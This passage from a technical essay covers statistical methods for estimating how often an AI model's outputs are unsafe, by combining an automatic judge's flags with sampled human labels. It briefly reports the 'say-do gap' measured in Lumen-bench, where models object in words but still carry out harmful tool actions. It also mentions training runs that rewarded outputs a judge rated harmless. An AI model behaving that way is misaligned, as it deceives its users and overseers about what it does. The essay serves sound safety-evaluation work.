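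The formula would not perform well on the invented audit if evaluators applied it to the whole population. The overall estimate of 2.88% is as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 3,900. The formula would therefore treat the estimate as if it came from about 112 unsafe outputs in such a sample, although all the uncertainty comes from three misses. The resulting interval, about 238 to 345, has the same faults as the Wald interval. It's better to compute limits for the unflagged stratum separately.

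The judge's estimated recall of 83% is also very uncertain, because it depends on the number of misses. With the lower limit of 10 misses in the population, recall would be 240/250, or 96%, and with the upper limit of 140 it would be 240/380, or 63%.

### When the sample contains no misses

If the 600 sampled outputs contain no misses, the Wald method estimates 240 unsafe outputs with a standard error of zero. A standard error of zero would be right if people had read all 9,600 unflagged outputs, but they read only one in sixteen.

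When a sample contains no misses, we can calculate how high the miss rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of that result. If the rate is p, a sample of 600 contains no misses with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 0.498%, or about 48 of the 9,600 outputs. This is a *one-sided 95% bound*, because it limits how high the rate could be but not how low. The *rule of three* approximates the bound as 3 divided by the number of labels, here 3/600 or 0.5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. (The table's upper limit for zero misses is higher, at 299, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above it.) The hypergeometric calculation lowers the bound slightly, to 46 outputs.

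An audit that finds no misses is consistent with an unsafe rate as high as about 2.88%, which is also the estimate from an audit that finds three misses. To rule out ten or more misses, people would have to read about 2,500 unflagged outputs and find them all safe.

The rule also applies to the HPV test's 100% sensitivity for grade 3 changes and cancer in the Indian screening study. Colposcopy found no such case among the 304 screen-negative women who had one, but this is consistent with up to about 16 cases among all 1,598 screen-negative women, more than the 11 found in the whole study.

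Lawyers have a similar problem when they search large archives for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example in which a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it does not retrieve, so true recall is 25%. If reviewers read 100 documents from each group, the average estimate of recall is 31%, and about one in twenty samples of unretrieved documents contains nothing relevant, which makes recall appear perfect. Webber found that the normal interval's coverage of the true recall was often too low. A Bayesian method based on the hypergeometric distribution was the most accurate in the simulations.

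Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own work benefit from reading less if they report only a point estimate, because a smaller sample is more likely to contain no misses. In the invented example with 48 misses in the population, a sample of 600 has less than a 5% chance of containing none, while a sample of 100 has a 60% chance. Reporting the upper bound removes this incentive, because a sample of 100 with no misses would still be consistent with nearly 290 in the population.

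### The bootstrap and the few-false-negatives simulation

The *bootstrap* is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. A computer repeatedly resamples the existing human labels with replacement, recalculates the estimate each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the 600 labels contain no misses, no resample can contain any, so the interval has zero width. With three misses, the bootstrap interval runs from 240 to about 352. Its lower end is below the 243 unsafe outputs already found, and its upper end is well below Clopper–Pearson's 380.

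Cronin and Vickers found a published example of the zero problem. In a study of a self-collected HPV test, 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination, and the corrected sensitivity was 100% because none of the people examined was a false negative. One false negative would have lowered it to 70%. The study gave no confidence interval, and the bootstrap would not have helped to find one.

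They also ran a simulation to measure how unreliable the corrected estimates are. They generated 5,000 patients, about 10% of them ill, with test scores that tended to be higher in the ill. The test's true AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.750. They then hid most patients' diagnoses, though less often for high scorers, and applied the Begg and Greenes correction. In the first five trials that kept about 10% of the diagnoses, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, little better than guessing, to 0.852.

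Cronin and Vickers repeated this 2,000 times for each of several verification patterns, with a bootstrap interval each time.

| Patients verified | Who was verified | Mean corrected AUC | Middle 95% of estimates | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mostly high scorers | 0.758 | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 30% | Mostly high scorers | 0.752 | 0.677 to 0.813 | 89% |
| 60% | Mostly high scorers | 0.750 | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
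| 10% | Spread more evenly | 0.751 | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost no low scorers | 0.728 | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

In the last two rows, verifying 60% of patients gave worse intervals than verifying 10%, because almost none of the 60% had low scores, and the false negatives were among the low scorers. In that scenario, 98% of trials found no false negatives in the lowest fifth of scores. A safety audit could make the same mistake by spending most of a large labelling budget on flagged outputs.

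The simulation measured AUC, so its coverage figures don't carry over directly to an unsafe rate. But the mechanism is the same, and a contrasting example supports this explanation. In a heart disease study with 32 false negatives, Cronin and Vickers calculated that the corrected sensitivity of 65% would have risen only to 68% with 25 false negatives and fallen only to 62% with 40.

Cronin and Vickers suspect that no correction can overcome a count of zero false negatives. That is right for the point estimate but too pessimistic for the interval, at least when the negatives were sampled at random, because the rule of three then gives a valid upper bound. They add that the random sample of negatives must be large enough to include a useful number of false negatives.

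### Many answers to one prompt

In the example, the evaluators drew the 600 outputs individually at random, so the hypergeometric interval for the number of unsafe outputs among these 10,000 is correct even if answers to the same prompt closely resemble each other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, cites an econometric result that the need to adjust for clustering depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned treatments, and that correlation within groups is not enough to establish it. The evaluators would need to adjust for clustering if they sampled whole prompts or wanted to generalize to prompts they didn't use.

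Suppose the 9,600 unflagged outputs are 20 answers to each of 480 prompts. The evaluators draw 30 prompts at random and have people read all 20 answers to each, so that the labelers don't have to learn a new context for every output. This again gives 600 labels with inclusion probabilities of 1/16, so three misses still give an unbiased estimate of 288. But the uncertainty now depends on how the misses are spread across prompts. If they come from three different prompts, the standard error is about 26 outputs. If they all come from one prompt, it is about 46, because the sample contains only one prompt that produces misses.

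The survey statistician Leslie Kish summarized this in the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. As *GYROval* gives it, the formula is

1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

where n̄ is the average number of labels per cluster and ρ is the correlation between labels in the same cluster. At the earlier correlation of 0.2, the design effect is again 4.8, so the 600 labels are worth about 125 independent ones. Applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to this smaller effective sample raises the upper limit from 380 unsafe outputs to around 610.

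Finding no misses is also weaker evidence, because the independent observations are the 30 prompts and the bound therefore applies to prompts. Up to 44 of the 480 prompts could still produce misses, with up to 20 misses each.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much clustering affects the standard error in evaluations of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. Miller recommends grouping the scores by passage or question when calculating the standard error. For repeated answers to one question, this means averaging them and treating each question as one observation.

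*GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters for this remedy, so thirty prompts would be too few. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. Bowyer and colleagues also tested Miller's clustered standard errors in small simulated evaluations and found coverage too low. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors also share the Wald interval's worst fault, since they are zero when the sample contains no misses.

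Evaluators who only want to describe the existing outputs can avoid most of this by sampling outputs individually, so that the labels cover as many prompts as possible.

### Lumen-bench

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) reweighted a much smaller human audit. They gave 30 language models harmful workplace requests in five languages and tools for acting on them, such as one that filters job candidates. They focused on the *say-do gap*, in which a model refuses or objects in words but carries out the harmful action anyway. A judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorted 16,822 responses with substantive tool calls into four categories and labelled 8.57% of them say-do gaps.

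One of the researchers, a native Portuguese speaker, then labelled 83 of the Portuguese responses without knowing which model had produced them.

| Judge's category | Share of the 16,822 | Human labels | Say-do gaps by human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 86.19% | 24 | 2 |
| Say-do gap | 8.57% | 21 | 14 |
| Redirected, for example by reporting the request | 4.07% | 25 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 1.17% | 13 | 0 |

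Weighting each stratum by its share of the population gives 86.19% × 2/24 + 8.57% × 14/21, or 12.89%. More than half of this comes from the two say-do gaps found in the first row. Each label in that row stands for about 604 responses, compared with 16 in the invented example. If the researcher had found one gap there, the estimate would be about 9.3%, and with three, about 16.5%.

Bonás and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 4.89% to 24.08% by bootstrapping within each stratum. The lower end matches the estimate from resamples that omit both influential labels, which is about one resample in eight. The upper end is probably too low. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 2 in 24 is 1.0% to 27.0%, and using 27.0% for that stratum while keeping the others at their observed rates raises the estimate to about 29%. The bootstrap also assigns no uncertainty to the two strata with no say-do gaps,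 but this matters little here because together they hold only about 5% of the responses.

The judge's rate of 8.57% lies inside the interval, so the human labels do not show that the judge undercounts say-do gaps. Bonás and colleagues call their figures "sensitivity estimates, not bounds" because they assume the judge makes the same errors in the other four languages as in Portuguese, and only one person labelled the responses.

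The same 83 labels could have given a narrower interval. If the share of say-do gaps had stayed the same, moving 20 labels from the redirected responses to the complied ones would have cut the standard error from about 4.9 percentage points to about 3.7.

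## How can the judge's scores make the human labels go further?

In *Lumen-bench*, moving 20 labels from one stratum to another would have cut the standard error by about a quarter without any extra reading. Evaluators can use a judge's verdicts and scores to find where such moves will help. The verdicts and scores can also improve the estimate after people finish reading, but this second use matters much less when harm is rare.

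### Dividing 1,000 labels between the strata

*Neyman allocation* divides a fixed number of labels among strata so that the standard error is as small as possible. Each stratum's share is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. If a fraction p of the stratum's outputs is unsafe, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half of the outputs are unsafe and close to zero when nearly all are safe.

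| Stratum | Outputs | Unsafe rate | Standard deviation | Outputs × standard deviation | Labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 60% | 0.490 | 196 | 224 |
| Unflagged | 9,600 | 0.5% | 0.071 | 677 | 776 |

This split would leave 176 flagged outputs unread and reduce the standard error from about 27 outputs to about 25. Evaluators who still want to read every flagged output could reach the same precision with about 88 extra labels from the unflagged stratum, which is little extra work in most safety audits. Having people check every flag lets the developer investigate each of the 240 confirmed failures. It also confines the sampling error to the unflagged stratum, where the exact limits for small counts apply.

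The best split depends on the miss rate, which the evaluators don't know before the audit. Neyman allocation would assign 392 labels to the flagged outputs if the miss rate were 0.1%, but only 127 if it were 2%. Evaluators usually estimate the rate from a small pilot sample, but a pilot of 100 unflagged outputs would probably find no misses. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so the formula would assign no further labels to the stratum that contains every miss. *Who Is the Regression About?* avoids this by replacing an observed rate of zero with the rule-of-three bound, which is 3% for a pilot of 100. The unflagged stratum would then get about 890 of the next 1,000 labels.

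Labels from the pilot still count towards the final estimate. An output with a 1% chance of selection in the pilot and a 9% chance in the main sample has an overall inclusion probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.91, or about 9.9%. (Stopping as soon as the estimate looks good is a different matter, because it invalidates ordinary intervals.)

The same study describes a case where auditing only the flags would have been badly misleading. It used a language model to flag remote jobs in 35,618 LinkedIn postings, then compared their pay with that of other jobs. About 95% of the flags were correct according to the text of the postings. But the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote, and the missed jobs paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs that it caught. The estimated pay premium for remote work was about 9% using the model's labels and about 15% after correction.

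In an audit of 350 postings, some flagged and some not, misses accounted for an estimated 91% of this bias (90% interval 58% to 99%). The study therefore recommends labelling more unflagged postings next, but this advice depends on the labeller. A rule that treats a posting as remote if its location is only the name of the country recovered many of the misses. Their share of the bias then fell to about half, and the recommendation changed to labelling more postings from both groups.

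The 91% refers to bias in a pay comparison, not in the share of jobs that are remote. In a simple rate, each error counts once, whatever the job pays, so the invented judge's 160 false alarms contribute more error than its estimated 48 misses. Further labels should still go to the unflagged stratum, because people have already corrected the false alarms.

### Sampling the unflagged outputs by risk

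Many judges return a probability or a risk score as well as a verdict. Suppose that in the invented example, 960 of the 9,600 unflagged outputs have borderline scores, and these contain 40 of the 48 misses. The other 8,640 have very low scores and contain the remaining 8 misses. Neyman allocation would divide the 600 labels for unflagged outputs as follows.

| Unflagged group | Outputs | Misses | Labels | Weight of each label |
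|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 960 | 40 | 253 | 3.8 |
| Low score | 8,640 | 8 | 347 | 24.9 |

The standard error falls from about 27 outputs to about 17. A uniform sample of the unflagged outputs would need about 1,330 labels to reach the same standard error.

Evaluators can also give each output its own inclusion probability. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a study of how language models label online comments, derive the best probabilities for a given budget. For estimating an overall rate, these probabilities are proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance that people will label the output unsafe. People are then about ten times as likely to read an output with a predicted chance of 1% as one with a predicted chance of 0.01%, although the first chance is a hundred times the second.

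This can go badly wrong if the judge gives a harmful output an extremely low score. Suppose one such output has an inclusion probability of 1/2,000. In nearly every audit, nobody reads it and the estimate is slightly too low. In one audit out of 2,000, somebody reads it, and that single label adds 20 percentage points to the estimated unsafe rate. The estimator is still unbiased, but this one output contributes a variance of about 2,000, compared with about 716 for the whole original estimate.

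A minimum inclusion probability prevents this. If the minimum is 1/50, no label can count more than 50 times. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) builds such a minimum into Neyman's rule, so the rule never gives an output a lower probability. Yue and Vance instead draw at least a tenth of the labels in each wave after the pilot uniformly at random. This keeps the variance to at most about ten times what uniform sampling would give with the same predictions, however poor the scores are.

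Even with a minimum, sampling by risk weakens an audit's evidence about the outputs with low scores. A uniform sample of 600 would include about 540 of them. If people found no misses there, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 48 misses in that group. With only 347 labels from the group, the same result would give a bound of 75, and about 72% of such samples would contain none of the 8 misses. Sampling by risk suits evaluators who mainly want a precise estimate, but those who mainly worry about harm that the judge confidently passes should stay closer to uniform sampling.

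Pinterest has used a risk-based design every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues want to know what share of the day's views went to posts that break a given policy. They draw each post with a probability proportional to

C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views the post received, s is its risk score, and ν and γ control how strongly each one counts. Pinterest sets both to 1. A post with many views or a high score is therefore more likely to enter the sample, and the estimate divides its views by its probability of selection. A rarely viewed post has a low probability, but it also contributes few views, so the two effects cancel and only the risk score can make one label count much more than another.

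The constant ε keeps every post's probability above zero, but Dobi and colleagues recommend setting it below the lowest observed score, so it does little to prevent large weights. The system instead tracks the effective sample size. For a new policy, the team looks for the smallest γ that yields enough violating posts while keeping the effective sample size above a target. In their simulations, values between about 0.5 and 2 worked well, and higher values quickly became harmful. The system gives new posts that don't have a score yet a stand-in, such as the day's median.

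The team labels the sampled posts with a language model that it has checked against the majority vote of three people. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review, but random sampling cannot correct the model's mistakes.

### Predictions plus a correction

Scores can also enter the calculation after people have finished labelling. *Augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW) starts with a prediction mᵢ for every output, then uses the human labels to correct the predictions:

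(1/N) × Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ)]

For each output that people label, the formula adds the label minus the prediction, divided by the inclusion probability, to the prediction. For every other output, it uses only the prediction. Rᵢ/πᵢ averages 1 over all possible samples, so the two mᵢ terms cancel on average and leave yᵢ. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the predictions are very inaccurate. Kim calls the estimator *doubly robust* because it works if either the predictions or the inclusion probabilities are right, and the inclusion probabilities are always right in a planned audit.

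The cancellation holds only if the prediction for an output does not depend on that output's own human label. Ameur and colleagues ensure this by *cross-fitting*. They divide the data into parts and predict the labels in each part with a model fitted to the other parts.

The judge's flags can serve as predictions, with 1 for a flagged output and 0 for an unflagged one. In the invented example, the predictions add up to 400. People overturned 160 of the flags, each with a weight of 1, so the correction for the flagged stratum is −160. The three misses, each with a weight of 16, add 48. The result is 400 − 160 + 48 = 288, the same as plain weighting gave.

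Changing the predictions to 60% for flagged outputs and 0.5% for unflagged ones would still give an estimate of 288. A prediction that is the same for every output in a stratum cancels out, because the weights of the labelled outputs in each stratum already add up to the stratum's size. AIPW can therefore change the estimate only if the predictions differ within a stratum.

The 960 borderline outputs provide such a difference. Suppose earlier audits suggest that 4% of borderline outputs are misses and almost none of the others are. A uniform sample of 600 should contain about 60 borderline outputs, but this one contains 70, including all three misses. Plain weighting doesn't correct for the extra borderline outputs and gives an estimate of 16 × 3 = 48 misses. AIPW starts with a prediction of 0.04 × 960 = 38.4 misses. The same 4% rate predicts 0.04 × 70 = 2.8 misses in the sample, so finding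 3 adds only 16 × (3 − 2.8) = 3.2. The estimate is about 42 misses, or 282 unsafe outputs in all.

Across repeated samples, however, this adjustment reduces the standard error only from 26.8 outputs to 26.4. Even in the borderline group, 24 out of 25 outputs are safe, so the predictions cannot identify which outputs are misses. Predictions close to 1 are the most informative, but the judge would already have flagged those outputs.

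| How evaluators use the judge, with 1,000 human labels | Standard error, in outputs |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 |
| Flags in the analysis, with uniform sampling | 36 |
| People read all 400 flagged outputs and a uniform sample of the rest | 27 |
| The same sample, with scores in the analysis | 26 |
| People read all 400 flagged outputs and sample the rest by score | 17 |

In this example, nearly all of the benefit from finer scores comes from a better choice of outputs to read. Yue and Vance's simulated audits also showed a benefit from using scores to choose what to label. Their method, which uses scores for both sampling and prediction, gave intervals 0.75 times as wide as those of a method that used the same predictions but sampled uniformly. The uniform method would need roughly 1.8 times as many labels to match that width. Yue and Vance were estimating trends, such as whether comments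 become more toxic deeper in a discussion, so the exact gain won't carry over to an unsafe rate.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a popular recent method for combining human and automatic labels, is closely related to AIPW. It averages the automatic labels over all cases, then adds the average gap between human and automatic labels in a human-labelled sample. When every case has the same inclusion probability, this is AIPW with the automatic labels as predictions, and Ameur and colleagues treat the two as one baseline. *Who Is the Regression About?* applies the same correction to a stratified audit by weighting each gap by one over its inclusion probability. A variant, PPI++, also adjusts how much the estimate relies on the predictions. But better predictions don't make up for an unsuitable sample. In the worst of Yue and Vance's simulated audits, nominal 95% intervals from PPI++ covered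 the truth only 55% of the time, because uniform samples seldom included the few comments that mattered most.

### How many human labels the judge replaces

Kim derives a formula for planning this kind of evaluation. Suppose the evaluators want the precision that n\* human labels would give without a judge. They run the judge on N outputs and have people label each one with the same probability π. The required probability satisfies

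N/n\* = 1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − R²)

where R² is the squared correlation between the human labels and the labels predicted from the judge. In Kim's example, the target is 200, the judge labels 2,000 outputs, and R² is 0.70. The left side is 10, so (1 − π)/π must be 30 and π must be 1/31. People therefore need to label about 65 outputs to do the work of 200.

Running the judge on more outputs has limited value, because people must still label at least n\* × (1 − R²) outputs, which is 60 here, however large N becomes. The formula also depends on a guess about R², usually from a pilot study. If the true value is 0.50, the same 65 labels are equivalent to only about 125 labels used without the judge's scores. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of R².

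R² can be much lower than the judge's rate of agreement with people. The invented judge agrees with people on an estimated 97.9% of outputs, mainly because both label most outputs safe, but its R² is only about 0.49. By Kim's formula, 1,000 uniformly sampled labels combined with the judge's scores would give an estimate about as precise as 1,780 labels alone. A developer who planned the audit using 0.979 in place of R² would label far too few outputs.

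Kim also considers two groups of cases, where the judge predicts human labels better in one group than in the other. With 500 cases in each group and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the plan with the fewest human labels uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. Another plan with the same precision uses 150 and 45, more than twice as many. The best split usually saves little compared with labelling both groups at the same rate. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%, with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1, and the saving is barely 2% with values of 0.6 and 0.3.

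These savings are small partly because Kim's formula assumes that the human labels vary equally in both groups. In the safety example, the standard deviation is 0.49 among flagged outputs and 0.07 among unflagged ones, so the two groups should be sampled at very different rates. This is why reading every flagged output cuts the standard error from 36 to 27.

### Correcting the judge's rate with its error rates

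Another approach starts with the judge's flag rate and corrects it for known errors. Let s be the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. If the true unsafe rate is θ, the judge should flag a share sθ + f(1 − θ) of all outputs. Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which dates from a 1978 article on medical screening:

θ = (flag rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

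The weighted labels in the invented example give a sensitivity of 83.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.65%. The corrected rate is (4.00% − 1.65%) ÷ (83.3% − 1.65%), or 2.88%. This matches the weighted estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, because the error rates come from the same table as that estimate and the formula just recovers it from them.

Without weights, the labels give a sensitivity of 98.8% and a false-positive rate of 160/757, or 21.1%. The corrected unsafe rate is then (4.0% − 21.1%) ÷ (98.8% − 21.1%), or about −22%. Evaluators would notice that a negative rate is impossible, but they could miss a smaller error that produced a believable rate.

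The correction is most tempting when a developer has already measured the judge's error rates on another model and wants to avoid labelling new outputs. For rare harms, the false-positive rate has to be almost exactly right. If the earlier measurement gave a false-positive rate of 2.5% instead of 1.65%, the corrected unsafe rate would be 1.86%. If it gave 4%, the corrected rate would be zero.

Ameur and colleagues show why error rates may not carry over even if the judge never learns which model it is grading. They study *agents*, language models that complete tasks through a series of actions, and each agent produces different records of its work. A judge may be accurate on short records and poor on long ones. In one earlier analysis they cite, but did not rerun, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest records and only 18% to 48% among the longest. If s₀ and f₀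 are the error rates from the calibration data and s and f are the true ones for a new agent, the correction has a bias of

[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(f − f₀)] ÷ (s₀ − f₀)

When θ is close to zero, the first term nearly vanishes and the second has almost its full effect. An error in the false-positive rate therefore passes almost directly into the estimate, while even a large error in sensitivity changes it little.

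In a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, one method estimated each agent's success rate by correcting the judge's scores with error rates from a single calibration set. Its largest bias was 0.245, or 24.5 percentage points. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. AIPW with randomly chosen human labels from each agent kept the largest bias below 0.003, and its intervals contained the truth 94% to 95% of the time. Individual AIPW estimates were still off by about 0.02 on average. Because the data were partly simulated, the 0.245 figure shows how large the bias from reused error rates can be but doesn't establish its typical size.

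Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each type of record did not solve the problem in another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, which divided records into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, the groups with enough labels covered only 21% of the new agent's records, and the average error was 0.188. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 0.077. AIPW with human labels for a random 12% of the new agent's records had an average error of about 0.02. When people can label some of the new agent's outputs, doing so is clearly a better use of their time than labeling more calibration records.

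Yue and Vance found that the correction can even strengthen a false pattern. In a large set of news comments, crowd workers' labels showed toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points with each further level of reply. Labels from Anthropic's Claude Haiku showed it rising by 0.93 points, largely because Haiku tended to call comments toxic if they contained the word "you", which is more common in deep replies. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates increased the false rise to 2.02 points.

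Pinterest uses the Rogan–Gladen correction more safely. Dobi and colleagues estimate the language model's error rates on posts drawn by the same random design as the main sample, so the rates apply to the population being measured. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction only when the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias could be mistaken for a real change.

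### Could a stronger judge read the unflagged outputs?

A more capable judge could read all 9,600 unflagged outputs at little cost, so evaluators might hope to use it instead of the human sample. The earlier result from Lee and colleagues is only limited evidence against this, because of how the researchers found the ten harmful outputs they tested. Jev had confidently passed all ten, and frontier models caught at most one.

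The audit covered 200 outputs from the last 50 steps of two training runs that gave a Llama model higher rewards for outputs Jev rated harmless. The researchers stratified the outputs by the verdicts of Jev and Qwen3Guard, another automatic judge. The sample contained 98 outputs that both judges passed, 60 that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, 40 on which Jev was uncertain, and 2 that Jev confidently flagged. Eight of the ten confident misses came from the group of 60. The ten therefore overrepresent cases where the two judges disagreed, and the unweighted result of one in ten does not estimate the share of Jev's misses that a frontier model would catch. Even if the ten were a simple random sample, the 95% interval for that share would run from 0.3% to 44.5%.

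The human labels are also doubtful. The two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did not both call any of the ten outputs harmful. When they disagreed, the final label followed one annotator chosen for that purpose. A frontier model that called these outputs safe may have given the same label as the other annotator.

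The responses that people had labelled before the study give better evidence that judges share blind spots. Llama Guard 3 also missed half of Jev's 30 confident misses there, and WildGuard, another open classifier, missed 16. Both judges are small, however, and Lee and colleagues did not test the frontier models on these responses, so it is unclear whether a much stronger judge has the same blind spots.

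The audit shows that a second judge's verdicts cannot simply replace human labels. People confirmed harm in only 8 of the 60 outputs that Qwen3Guard flagged after Jev had confidently passed them. If the researchers had treated Qwen3Guard's verdicts as correct, they would have counted more than seven times as many misses in that group. A stronger judge, the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol, was more useful on the outputs where Jev was uncertain. It caught 8 of the 9 that people labelled harmful, but it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

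Using several judges doesn't remove the need for human labels either. Ameur and colleagues prove that the pattern of agreement among three judges can reveal the true rate without any human labels, but only if each judge is better than chance and their errors are independent given the true label and the type of record. In their simulation, the average error of this method rose from 0.009 to 0.034 as the judges' errors became more alike, while AIPW with human labels for a random 10% of cases stayed below 0.01. Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority answer can reduce accuracy. If the judge is right about a certain kind of output 40% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right only 35% of the time.

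A stronger judge can still help if evaluators treat its verdicts as another score. Suppose it reads the 9,600 unflagged outputs in the invented example and flags 100. People label all 100, plus a random 500 of the remaining 9,500, which keeps the total at 1,000 labels. If the new flags include half of the 48 misses, the standard error falls from about 27 outputs to about 21. If they include only 5 of the 48, the standard error rises to about 28, because 100 labels went to outputs that were nearly all safe.

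## What makes the weighted estimate wrong?

The standard errors given so far are valid only if the evaluators drew the unflagged outputs at random with known probabilities and people labelled each one correctly. If the draw was faulty, the labelled outputs don't represent the unread ones, and labelling errors make the estimate wrong even when the draw was sound. Weighting corrects neither problem, and it multiplies any mistake about an unflagged output by 16.

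### Faults in the draw

A tempting mistake is to let reviewers choose what to read. Suppose they skim the 9,600 unflagged outputs, read the 600 that look most suspicious, and find 30 of the 48 unsafe ones. Weighting each by 16 (9,600/600) gives an estimate of 480 instead of 48. The weight is wrong because each output's chance of selection depended on how harmful it looked. Nobody recorded those chances, so the estimate can't be corrected by reweighting. The audit shows only that at least 270 outputs are unsafe.

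Reviewers can still hand-pick outputs they find suspicious if they keep them separate from the random sample. They could set aside 50 before the draw, read them all, and give each a weight of 1. If they then drew 600 at random from the remaining 9,550, each of those would have a weight of about 15.9.

Recorded probabilities do fix the estimate if someone changes the judge or its threshold after the draw, because the new flags no longer show how likely each output was to be labeled. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that the judge flags 200 more outputs. People have read only 12 of these, and 2 are unsafe. An analyst who treats all 600 flagged outputs as one stratum has 412 labels, 242 of them unsafe, and scales these up to an estimate of 352 unsafe outputs. The one unsafe output found among those still unflagged adds another 16, for a total of 368. The original weights still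 give 288, and they put the new judge's estimated precision at (240 + 2 × 16)/600, or 45%.

Weighting requires every output to have some chance of selection, but some may have none. If 300 unflagged outputs are in a language that none of the readers knows, the evaluators may leave them out of the draw, and the weighted sample then contains no information about them. The evaluators can report a rate for the other 9,700 outputs or a range for all 10,000. With three misses among 600 outputs drawn from the 9,300 readable unflagged ones, the range runs from 2.87%, if none of the 300 are harmful, to 5.87%, if all of them are. This range does not allow for sampling error.

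Duplicates bias the estimate when an output's weight doesn't match the number of times it should count. For example, the unflagged outputs might include 2,000 copies of one stock refusal. To save work, the evaluators delete the extra copies and draw 600 of the 7,601 distinct texts that remain. If they keep the weight of 16, they will estimate 61 misses on average instead of 48, because they removed only safe outputs before the draw. If they know how many copies each text had, they can correct this by counting each label as the number of copies divided by the text's recorded chance of selection. If a logging error recorded one output twice, each copy should instead count as half.

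Finally, even if the sample is drawn correctly, the prompts may differ from those the model receives in use. The estimate is then right for the 10,000 outputs but wrong for the model's behaviour after release. Harm rates can vary widely with the prompts. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a streaming video generator. Their automatic judge found harm in 2.7% of the videos made from everyday prompts, 23.8% of those from innocent requests in risky settings such as an amateur boxing match, and 30.7% of those from requests that implied a harmful scene without naming it.

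The audit's inclusion probabilities can't correct this, because they describe how outputs entered the sample, not how prompts entered the test. Knowing the real mix of prompts helps somewhat. Suppose half of the invented test prompts are adversarial and account for 270 of the estimated 288 unsafe outputs. The unsafe rate is then 5.4% for adversarial prompts and 0.36% for ordinary ones. If only 1% of real prompts are adversarial, the rate in use would be about 0.41%. But this assumes that the test prompts of each kind resemble real ones. It also depends on the estimate of 18 unsafe outputs from ordinary prompts, which could easily come from two confirmed flags and a single miss with a weight of 16.

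### Outputs that nobody could judge

Readers will sometimes answer "cannot judge", perhaps because an output contains chemistry they don't understand. Suppose this happens with 12 of the 600 unflagged outputs, and the other 588 include the three misses. Dropping the 12 raises the weight of the rest from 16 to 9,600/588, or about 16.3. The estimate barely changes, but only because dropping the 12 assumes they are unsafe as rarely as the outputs readers could judge.

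| What the 12 unlabelled outputs are | Estimated unsafe outputs | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 288 | 2.88% |
| Unsafe as often as the other 588 | 289 | 2.89% |
| 2 unsafe, 10 safe | 320 | 3.20% |
| All unsafe | 480 | 4.80% |

The 12 outputs could therefore add as many as 12 × 16 = 192 unsafe outputs to the estimate. The first and last rows are bounds that allow only for the missing labels. Including sampling error widens the range to about 250 to 630. In the flagged stratum, 12 missing labels could change the count by at most 12. In the largest unflagged stratum of the LinkedIn audit in *Who Is the Regression About?*, one reading can represent 300 postings, so a single missing label there could change the count by up to 300.

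The hard cases are probably less safe than the easy ones, so some evaluators count them as failures. In *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* (2026), annotators checked whether models' outputs were faithful and properly supported, and an answer of "Unclear" counted against the model. In the invented audit, this rule would give 4.80%. That is a reasonable cautious figure, but it is an upper bound and shouldn't be reported as the estimate.

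Cao and colleagues faced the problem of missing labels when they audited their own judge. For the expanded audit, they recruited 50 non-authors to label 790 chunks as safe, arguable or harmful, with at least three people labeling each chunk. The sample consisted of 150 chunks that the judge had labeled harmful, 150 that it had not, and every chunk from 70 complete videos. The researchers weighted each chunk by the inverse of its inclusion probability. Every chunk received its planned judgments, so this audit didn't need a correction for missing labels. They mention a "completion-rate correction" only for an earlier, partly completed audit, and give neither its formula nor its results.

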